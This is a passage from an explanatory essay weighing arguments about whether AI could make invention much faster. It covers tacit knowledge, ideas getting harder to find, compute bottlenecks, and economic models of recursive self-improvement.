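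He went further in November, in a video for investors before Anthropic sold shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable in Less Than 10 Years* reports his prediction that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness could stop being major unsolved problems for medicine in under ten years. The 2024 forecast counted only from the arrival of powerful AI, so a deadline counted from 2026 is bolder unless he thinks such AI is already here or very close. He was also trying to sell shares at the time. Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reports drug company executives' reply that AI cannot bypass development, trials and approval.

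Amodei was more careful soon afterwards. In remarks quoted in Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, he said that "all we have are early results" and that experiments and trials would still take time, though AI could speed them up substantially.

### How much speed-up the limits allow

Kelly and Amodei agree that nobody can make a cell work faster, and that even a brilliant physicist needs an accelerator. They disagree about how much of the time science takes is spent waiting for cells and equipment. Kelly suspects that thinking is only a small part of science, and that even perfect thinking would therefore save little time. Amodei believes that hundreds of major discoveries in biology are within reach, and that the field mainly lacks people clever enough to see the connections.

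Potter's estimates of how long past inventions were delayed give some support to each of them. Most modern inventions were delayed only briefly, so a cleverer inventor could not have made them much sooner. But the delays were longest in medicine, where Amodei expects the gain.

Other critics think that Amodei makes the limits too strict. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader complains that he imagines AI only slightly cleverer than the best people, when it could become far more capable and numerous. Another doubts that anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be bypassed, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. A participant also suggests that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold.

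Amodei had anticipated part of this in a footnote. He thinks AI will probably be used to build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine, because each further gain in intelligence is worth less once other factors limit progress. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with laboratory biology, which requires constant small decisions and fine manual skill. Even with better robots, a study of ageing in monkeys would still have to wait for the animals to age.

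Kelly and Amodei differ most in what they expect for ageing. Kelly thinks that immortality would take many generations of experiments on living things. Amodei's compressed century includes a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years, though he adds in another footnote that it might be hard to know within the decade whether this had happened. A decade is too short to see anyone reach 150, so the early evidence would have to come from biomarkers of ageing, and researchers would need to know how well those predict lifespan.

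## The view that invention depends on knowledge only people hold

Kelly and Amodei both assume that a machine can learn whatever people already know, and then has to wait for new data. Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that a machine can learn all of it, because he thinks much of what inventors rely on exists only in people's heads and working habits. He argued against Good's "last invention" in a March 2026 article, which Arab News ran as *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?* He grants for the sake of argument that future AI could learn, experiment and find genuinely new solutions, but still thinks Good was wrong.

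### Frey's case

Frey compares discovery to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because a small rubber seal failed in the cold, although the shuttle's engines and software were excellent. Similarly, AI could greatly speed up early medical research and still leave a drug stuck at clinical trials, manufacturing or approval. People would then move to the steps that were still slow.

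Most of this argument is about innovation rather than invention. Frey writes that the drug that gets stuck "never becomes an invention that improves lives", so he counts the trials and the factory as part of inventing. Someone who counts a working compound as an invention can accept his chain of steps and still expect machines to do the inventing.

Frey also sets a higher standard for AI than Good did. To make people unnecessary, AI would have to outperform people who use AI. Frey thinks that people and machines have different blind spots, so combining their judgement will keep beating either alone. His example is the board game Go, in which human amateurs found ways to beat programs far stronger than any person. In the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI’s potential for humanity* (2026), he says that nobody can be sure how well a superhuman program will work once circumstances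 change.

Different blind spots help only if the team can tell which choice is right, though. Suppose a machine picks the better of two designs 95 times in 100 and an engineer does so 80 times, including four of the machine's five failures. A team that always knew which choice was right when they disagreed would pick the better design 99 times. But the two disagree in 23 cases, and the machine is right in 19 of them. Unless the engineer can recognize the other four, overruling the machine will usually make things worse. Something similar happened in chess. For some years after a computer beat Kasparov in 1997, a person with a computer could beat a computer alone, but engines are now so strong that the person adds very little.

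Frey's remaining objection is that invention depends on knowledge only people hold. Henry Ford's achievement with the Model T was more in how he organized production than in the car's design. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited his factories because no blueprint contained the routines, the tooling, the order of the work or how workers solved daily problems on the shop floor. Rivals found Toyota's lean production system hard to copy for the same reason. Frey adds that industries would not cluster in places like Silicon Valley and the City of London if knowledge spread easily.

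These cases show that know-how does spread, though slowly. Ford's visitors came because they expected to learn by looking. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors opened a joint plant in California, mostly with workers from a General Motors factory that had closed. Toyota trained them, partly in Japan, by having them work alongside people who knew the system. Drawings alone would not have been enough. Within a few years the plant's quality was close to that of Toyota's own factories. General Motors took much longer to get similar results elsewhere.

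### What people know but cannot tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher. His best-known line, from *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi also had first-hand experience of invention. According to Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, he co-owned several patents and made a critical contribution to the one for the krypton lamp.

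Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of a cyclist who rides perfectly well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. He argues that a skilled person relies on many small movements while paying attention to the performance as a whole. Paying attention to the movements themselves spoils the performance, just as a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball.

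He thinks recognition works the same way. People know a familiar face at a glance, yet any description they give would fit millions of others. The British police had a file of 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even that gave them only one clue among several. Doctors learn to diagnose and zoologists learn to identify insects by practising under a teacher, because the textbook is useless on its own. In one experiment, volunteers saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They soon began to expect the shock at the right moments, but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones brought it on.

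Polanyi applies this to science. Nobody has managed to write strict rules for getting from particular observations to a general law, and he suggests that a scientist's hunches may come largely from clues the scientist cannot name. He goes further and claims that all knowledge rests on a tacit process, because even a written statement is useless until somebody understands it.

If he is right, a machine that works only from written rules will lack much of what a good inventor knows. This was a serious problem for the AI programs that engineers used to build by interviewing experts and typing in their rules. But he was writing about what people can state, and a machine can also learn from examples that nobody has turned into rules. Face recognition software now does what the 550 slides could not, and its makers can't fully list the features it uses either.

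*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes a more general argument of this kind about large language models. It argues that no set of rules could capture tacit knowledge, even in principle, because the variables in a skill continuously affect one another. It rejects the common explanation that there is just too much tacit knowledge to write down. The paper places the most valuable abilities of language models in the same category, so on this account machines have tacit knowledge too. Polanyi says that a pupil has to discover what the teacher cannot tell. The pupil need not be human but does need practice, and a model that has only read about cycling has not practised it.

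### Knowledge scattered among many people

Frey also relies on what he calls the "knowledge problem", an idea that goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that a planner would need to know the "particular circumstances of time and place", and no single person has that knowledge. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, an estate agent which houses have just come up for sale, and a manager which machine is standing idle.

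Most of these facts, unlike the cyclist's balance, are easy to put into words, but they are scattered among millions of people and soon go out of date. Statistics don't solve the problem, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters. Hayek concludes that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who can learn from prices what he needs to know about everywhere else. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though hardly any of them know why it became scarce.

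An AI in a distant data centre would be in much the same position as the planner. It might design a good pump without knowing that the local foundry's castings tend to crack, or that the customer's water is full of sand. Hayek also notes that two firms with the same technical facilities can have very different costs, which fits what Frey says about Toyota.

He accepts, however, that a well-chosen group of experts may be best placed to command the best scientific knowledge. Some inventions need little else. His argument also doesn't require the "man on the spot" to be human. A company could run a copy of its AI in every workshop, where it could observe local conditions and respond to prices as a person would.

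Some economists think AI could weaken even Hayek's argument against central control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI could record local knowledge that used to be tacit and process far more information centrally. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find that early evidence largely fits. In a comment on their work, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that headquarters holds a lot of tacit knowledge. For example, a café owner who got a chain's skill in marketing and supply from an AI might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb disagrees with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig about who would gain, but all three assume that AI can transfer tacit knowledge from one holder to another, which Frey doubts.

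### Civilisation as the inventor

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the software library Keras, argued more broadly in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence always belongs to a particular body, environment and upbringing. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A clever person who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and one born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and probably a language of fewer than 5,000 words.

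Chollet concludes that no single mind invents very much. He says that billions of people, working over thousands of years and storing their results in books, mathematics and computers, will eventually produce superhuman AI. That AI will then be one more contributor to civilisation, no more able than a person to build its own successor alone. He adds that although this collective process has long been improving itself, scientific progress has stayed roughly linear.

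In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that mice and chimpanzees depend on their environments too, and that this did not stop people from becoming much cleverer than either. He agrees that any mind needs some experience before it can deal with a new situation, but argues that it may not need much. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter. Human civilisation learned by trial and error without a teacher, so he sees no reason why a machine could not do the same.

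Chollet also claimed that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold, because the researchers would have to wait for their programs to run, but he can't believe it wouldn't speed up at all.

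Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But Go has fixed rules, and every game ends with a clear winner. People built civilisation by learning from harvests, diseases and collapsing bridges, which gave results much more slowly.

But Chollet's hairless ape is a poor model for an AI with an internet connection, which starts with a large part of civilisation's books and tools. His argument gives good reason to think that invention draws on accumulated human knowledge, but much less reason to think that only people can draw on it. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he said that "you can absolutely accelerate any problem-solving process", but that another part of the system then becomes the bottleneck. This view is fairly close to Kelly's and Amodei's.

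### The burden of knowledge

Accumulated knowledge is also a burden, because each generation of inventors has to learn it again. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) points out in *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”* that as knowledge grows, inventors have to learn more before they can add to it. They can spend more years learning, or they can learn a narrower field and work in teams with people who know the rest.

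Jones looked for both responses in about 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999, and found the ages of roughly 55,000 inventors from public records. The average number of inventors on a patent rose 35%, from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technology categories. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. People who invented alone also became more specialized, as their chance of switching fields between patents fell by about 6% per decade.

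He was surprised to find that first-time inventors were about 29 on average in 31 of the 36 categories, although the average team had 2.91 people in drugs and only 1.41 in amusement devices. He attributes this to people choosing their fields. Few would train for many extra years to work on drugs if they could earn as much from amusement devices, so inventors in difficult fields specialize more instead.

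The inventors whose ages Jones found were not a random sample, and teams might have grown partly because working together at a distance became easier. But patents that built on a larger body of earlier patents tended to have larger teams, as his theory predicts. The forum post *against the burden of knowledge* disputes that the theory explains why research has become less productive, and suggests that scientific institutions may waste the extra money.

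The burden shows how much an inventor has to know, but it exists because of human limits on learning, so it supports Frey less than it first seems to. Jones points out that people are born knowing little, absorb information at a limited rate, and can't transfer what they know the way they can transfer a machine or a building. Copies of a trained AI model don't have that limitation, so a model trained on every patent has already done most of the necessary learning for all of them. People trying to follow its work would still have to do that learning themselves, and they would have more to learn with everything it invented.

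How completely a machine escapes the burden depends on what has been written down. Jones uses the microprocessor as an example of teamwork. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. Probably only one person in the world did, a researcher called Federico Faggin. A machine that had read everything could have managed without Faggin if his methods were in print, but not if they were only in his head.

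### Learning by doing

A machine may be able to learn know-how that nobody has written down without getting it from people. Silver and Sutton are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they agree with Frey that human text is not enough. They think the best human data will soon run out, and that new theorems and technologies are by definition not in it. They propose AI agents that act in the world for months or years and learn from what happens.

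These agents would learn from measured results, whereas developers often train language models on people's opinions of their answers. A person can judge a cake better by eating it than by reading the recipe. Similarly, an agent looking for stronger materials could learn from measurements of tensile strength. Silver and Sutton think that relying on expert opinion limits what an AI can achieve, because the AI is never rewarded for an idea that the expert fails to appreciate. An AI trained on the best thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits, and would have needed experiments to find out that this was wrong.

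This is a good answer to Polanyi. A welding robot would not need a welder to explain his knack. It could develop its own by welding, measuring the joints and adjusting, though it couldn't explain that knack either. It could also detect local conditions, such as damp metal or an unreliable power supply, which partly answers Hayek.

Practice takes time, but robots can divide it among themselves. A welder who works 2,000 hours a year gets 20,000 hours of practice in ten years. A thousand robots working round the clock would get as many in 20 hours, though they might learn less, since practice is more useful when each hour builds on the one before. The method is less promising for the know-how Frey admires in Toyota, which lies in how a whole workforce cooperates. An agent would have to help run a factory to learn that, and might wait weeks to see whether a change had worked. Silver and Sutton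 concede that earlier programs of this kind did not move from simulated problems to open-ended real ones. They also accept that real-world trials take time, and suggest that this "may provide a natural brake" on AI improving itself. So a machine that no longer needed people's know-how would still face the delays that Kelly and Amodei describe.

### Consent and the law

Frey anticipates a simpler reply, that cameras, microphones and sensors everywhere could record what skilled people do. He answers that workers would have to cooperate, that recording everything would conflict with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and that the EU's AI Act gives no "free pass" to surveillance on that scale. He adds that some know-how and judgement might not be easy to digitize.

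The point about cooperation is strong, because a toolmaker who expects the recordings to replace him has good reason to keep his best tricks to himself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that if AI concentrates economic power, people may have less incentive to invest in their own skills, which would leave machines with less to record. But companies can pay for knowledge, and AI developers already pay specialists to write and correct training examples. One willing expert may be enough, since every copy of a model can use what that person teaches it.

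The legal argument is weaker. European data protection law covers information about identifiable people, so it hardly restricts a sensor that measures the temperature of a furnace, unless somebody can trace the readings to a particular worker. Firms in countries with looser rules could record more, and legislators can change the rules. An agent that learns from its own welding, as Silver and Sutton propose, does not need to film a welder, so the law does little to stop it.

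Frey does not estimate how much invention depends on unwritten know-how, and the extent probably varies widely by field. His main examples, Ford and Toyota, are about mass-producing cars. Uncooperative factory workers could delay a new car for years, but they would not delay a mathematical proof or a sorting algorithm, because neither requires a factory.

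## The view that it depends on how fast ideas get harder to find

Many economists treat AI as extra research effort and leave aside the question of what a machine can know. They think machines could invent much faster than people only if AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Researchers can try to measure both rates, and in 2026 several did.

### More researchers for the same growth

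In the early 1990s, several leading models of economic growth implied that a country with many more researchers would grow much faster. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that the record of industrialized countries contradicts this. (Benjamin Jones, who studied the burden of knowledge, is a different economist.) The number of American scientists and engineers working in research had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but the economy was not growing any faster. Charles Jones proposed a model in which long-run growth depends instead on how fast the population grows, because a growing population can keep supplying more researchers.

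Toby Ord of Oxford University gives the model's central equation in a recent paper on explosive growth, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026):

new technology per year = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology and *δ* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow, with 0.75 for *λ* and 2.4 for *β*. The larger *β* is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

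Bloom, Jones and colleagues later tested the idea on particular industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

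Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated the 18-fold figure by adding up the research spending of about 40 chip and equipment makers and dividing it by the pay of a skilled worker, rather than by counting researchers (longer working paper, 2017). It is hard to tell how much of a conglomerate's spending went on chips, but even their most conservative count gives an eightfold rise. They found much the same in most of the crops, medical fields and companies they looked at. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s.

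Surprisingly, ideas for improving chips got harder to find unusually slowly. Bloom and colleagues put *β* at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. With a *β* of 0.2, each doubling of a chip's density makes the next one only about 15% harder (2^0.2 is 1.15). With a *β* of 3.4, doubling the economy's productivity makes the same rate of growth more than ten times harder to achieve. Research productivity in chips still fell a long way because the industry went through more than 20 doublings in 43 years. It would have achieved about ten doublings, by the same arithmetic, if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level.

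Some economists disagree that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that firms were getting more patents from a given amount of research. The count alone is weak evidence, because a patent can cover a trivial idea, but the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth also stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the patents had not become more trivial. The part of firms' growth that patents do not explain did decline.

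Bloom and colleagues had partly conceded this point. They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and say that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That question is also more useful for a machine that improves itself, because the loop depends on how much better each machine is than the last, not on how many patents that took.

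### Chollet's earlier argument

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), François Chollet argued against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that scientific progress is roughly linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially for centuries. People did not understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, he wrote, and may have learned less in those 50 years than in the 50 before.

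He backed this up with a small simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random value and takes a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each has 100 points of effort to put into the most valuable combination of discoveries still available. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

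Chollet then imagined an AI that researches AI and rewrites itself after every discovery. Each discovery speeds up the next but is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. The AI's total knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling, and so does its speed. Its progress dwindles toward zero unless somebody gives it exponentially more computing power.

The conclusion depends on that factor being constant, but it isn't constant in his own simulation, where the value falls by 61% from the first researcher to the second and by only 21% from the second to the third. Chollet chose random numbers because he had no data, and he told readers to treat the model as "something you've read on a random blog". He also accepted that an AI with enough big discoveries ahead of it could progress exponentially for a while. Chips improved exponentially for more than 40 years, though this took exponentially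 growing effort.

### Three ways a feedback loop can go

Economists use elasticities to say when a loop speeds up. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If 1% more fertiliser raises a field's yield by 0.3%, the elasticity of yield with respect to fertiliser is 0.3.

The elasticity that matters here is the total feedback from a technology to its own improvement. Suppose a company has a fixed number of staff and chips, and its technology becomes 1% better. If it then improves the technology 1% faster, counting the absolute amount it adds each year, the total feedback is 1. When the technology has doubled, the yearly improvement has doubled too, so the next doubling takes exactly as long as the last. With a total feedback of *f*, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *f*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the three cases look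 like this:

| Total feedback | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | Endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 3.5 years | 20 years | Never finish |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years | Never finish |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 15 weeks | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |

With a feedback of 0.8, the loop still helps, but progress slows over time. Chips with a constant research effort also have this feedback, because a *β* of 0.2 leaves 1 − 0.2. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the acceleration sustains itself, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion.

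No real machine would become infinitely good after 7.7 years, and Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects one to. Ord compares such curves to exponential population growth, which can accurately describe the early years even though something eventually stops the growth. The formula would matter a great deal even if it held for only a few years.

### The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration

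A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked out what total feedback consists of in AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same ability with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. They hold the number of staff and chips fixed and ask what happens when efficiency rises a little, say by 1%:

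1. The improvement helps researchers find more improvements, but they have also used up some of the easy ones. Taken together, these effects change the speed of further progress by *s*%, where *s* is normally less than 1.
2. The 1% gain in efficiency also makes the next AI model *c*% more capable.
3. Each 1% of extra capability adds *r*% to research effort, so *c*% adds about *r* × *c*%.
4. Each 1% of extra research effort speeds up progress by *e*%, so the more capable model speeds it up by *e* × *r* × *c*%.
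5. The total feedback is therefore *s* + (*e* × *r* × *c*), and progress keeps accelerating if this is more than 1.

Subtracting *s* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *s* gives a version that is easier to measure:

*e* / (1 − *s*) × *r* × *c* > 1

The return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to better algorithms must multiply to more than 1. When ideas get harder to find, *s* falls, which reduces the return to research.

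The product could pass 1 while people were still doing much of the research. Full automation wouldn't be enough on its own, because if the product stayed below 1, Good's machines would make smaller and smaller gains even while doing all the research themselves.

### Putting numbers into it

Cunningham and colleagues have reasonable estimates for two of the three quantities. When progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. They use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, and they set the return at 1 because staff at leading AI companies and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled each year.

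They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests. They put the response of capability to better algorithms at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The condition becomes 1 × *r* × 6.5 > 1, so *r* has to be more than about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must add at least about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

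Nobody has measured *r* directly. For a rough guess, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In April 2026, Anthropic's own engineers estimated that Claude multiplied their output by about four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. That is well short of 15%, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain. They conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself but was getting stronger.

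The 9% could be too high or too low. The engineers were estimating their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think they very likely overestimated it. Research effort also includes experiments, so even a true fourfold gain in people's work would raise total research effort by less than fourfold. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If the first 12 points doubled output and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point is probably rising.

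The 15% is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 2.5-fold a year, for the early stage of training at the largest scale, to tenfold a year for all stages together. If research effort triples each year in every case, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research effort each point must add |
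|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the tenfold estimate, 9% per point would already be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months, but no company has published what it spends on running these tools, so Cunningham and colleagues could not include that spending.

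The figure of 6.5 is also based on the effects of companies adding compute, not of improving algorithms. Using it for algorithms assumes that doubling a method's efficiency is worth as much as doubling the compute. Some evidence suggests that recent methods help mainly in very large training runs. If so, better algorithms might add much less once the supply of chips stopped growing, and a loop driven by algorithms alone would be weaker than the calculation implies.

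So the calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for deciding whether the loop has passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish their spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers. They would most like to see an experiment that gives some teams a better model than others.

### When experiments need more compute

Even a loop that passes the threshold could stall later, and a shortage of compute for experiments is one likely reason. Researchers test many ideas in AI by training models with them. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its products. A million AI systems doing research with a fixed number of chips might produce far more ideas than they could test.

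How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace the compute used in experiments. Economists measure this with another elasticity, the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, thinking and compute are substitutes, so a lab with plenty of one can do without much of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce limits the lab's progress.

Suppose thinking and compute matter equally at the start, and a lab gets 100 times as much thinking but no more compute. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, its research effort rises about 30-fold. If it is 0.5, research effort rises only 1.98-fold, and no amount of extra thinking could more than double it. With that lower elasticity, a self-sustaining acceleration would be possible only if ideas were getting easier to find. But then people could have set it off without any AI. The economists Whitfill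 and Wu (2025) consider that fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

One attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers' thinking used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. A company that can easily use compute in place of thinking should respond by buying a lot more compute per researcher. The estimate was 2.58, based on 27 data points, each for one company in one year. This suggests that compute would not be much of a bottleneck.

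But the best AI models also grew enormously after 2014, so an experiment close to their full size needed far more compute by 2024. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without more experiments.

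We can't tell from the data which result is right. No company published its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and the estimate of 90% for experiments suggests that research may have used closer to nine times as much compute as training. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. But assuming a constant ratio also means assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate depends heavily on how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1.

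The second calculation also assumes that researchers will not get better at learning from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a lab can run a thousand of them with the resources needed for one full-size test. A fixed advantage of this kind would not remove the ceiling, but AI that kept finding ways to learn from smaller tests would keep raising it. Amodei makes a similar argument about experiments in biology.

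The calculation assumes that compute is fixed, but the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and revenue from better AI pays for more chips. A lab short of compute could still progress quickly, but no faster than new chips allowed.

### Gains that stay in easily checked tasks

AI may also improve faster at some kinds of research than others, because it learns most easily where it gets fast, reliable feedback. A computer can test in minutes whether a piece of code runs faster, and it can check a formal proof. But testing a new design for a large model can take an expensive training run, and nobody has a quick test for whether a research direction is worth years of work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow abilities, such as optimizing algorithms, than in the broad abilities that most of the economy needs.

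Even within AI research, a feedback loop in which AI improves only some of the steps can run out of gains. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only a step that uses half the compute in a training run, overall efficiency can at most double. Some steps also have limited room for improvement. If the software that runs a calculation on a chip already gets 50% of the speed the chip could deliver, better software can at most double that speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which AI progress speeds up for a time and then slows until AI learns to improve the remaining steps.

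Progress could also keep accelerating in a few fields without doing much for the rest of the world. They suggest that AI might solve old problems in mathematics and find new materials by computation while making slow progress in messier fields. Someone watching only the mathematics would then expect too much progress in other fields. But the narrow work might produce something general. For example, an AI trying only to raise its test scores could discover a way for models to learn a new job from a few examples, which would help in almost any field.

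Charles Jones makes a related argument about the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back.

### Better workers or more of them

The models so far mostly treat research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI finds this hard to believe, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore splits the condition into capability, which is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with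 a given amount of compute.

AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improved, AI would need almost no compute for its share of the tasks, but people would struggle to keep up with the rest. Improving capability alone would spread the same compute over more and more tasks, leaving less for each.

Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and another for capability, and an acceleration needs both to be above 1. The return for efficiency is 1.07, which is barely enough. It is the yearly growth of AI's efficiency at a fixed task, 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, divided by the growth of research staff, 0.86. The return for capability is 3.45. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, which is surprising because people who doubt AI's research ability usually point to tasks it can't do.

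The capability figure, though, depends on a long chain of assumptions. METR measures the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Since 2023, this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli assumes that longer tasks are harder and that tasks in AI research vary in length in the same way as the 96 tasks METR uses. Under these assumptions, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. But METR's tasks need clear scoring, and the hardest parts of research may be those that nobody knows how to score. For example, AI might be able to do a week of programming before it can handle a short conversation about which project to drop.

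Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values to allow for uncertainty. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges he drew from reflect only how much published estimates disagree. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other values combined.

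Tadepalli's result looks more favourable to an explosion than Cunningham and colleagues' 9% against a threshold of 15%, but Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI added enough research effort per point in the recent past, while Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if current trends in efficiency and capability continued. AI could easily have added too little effort so far, and progress might still accelerate later. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so a loop that passed both his tests could still stall for lack of chips.

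### How long each cycle takes

These conditions all concern how much each cycle of improvement gains. Two other models from 2026 also include how long a cycle takes. Ord calls this the generation time, and shows that progress cannot go to infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Similarly, Solomonoff's speed explosion would stay finite if manufacturing each chip always took six months.

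Progress could still be extremely fast. Ord points out that economists' usual equation gives nothing between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, but that other equations do. In one of them, the logarithm of a machine's ability grows exponentially. A company that takes the same time to build each generation of machines might see growth like that, with no date by which it had to end.

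Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares AI progress to an epidemic. A disease spreads when each patient infects more than one other person. Similarly, according to Burtsev, AI progress amplifies itself when each gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next cycle, after allowing for research getting harder. If the ratio between successive gains (the reproduction number) is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however much compute the company has.

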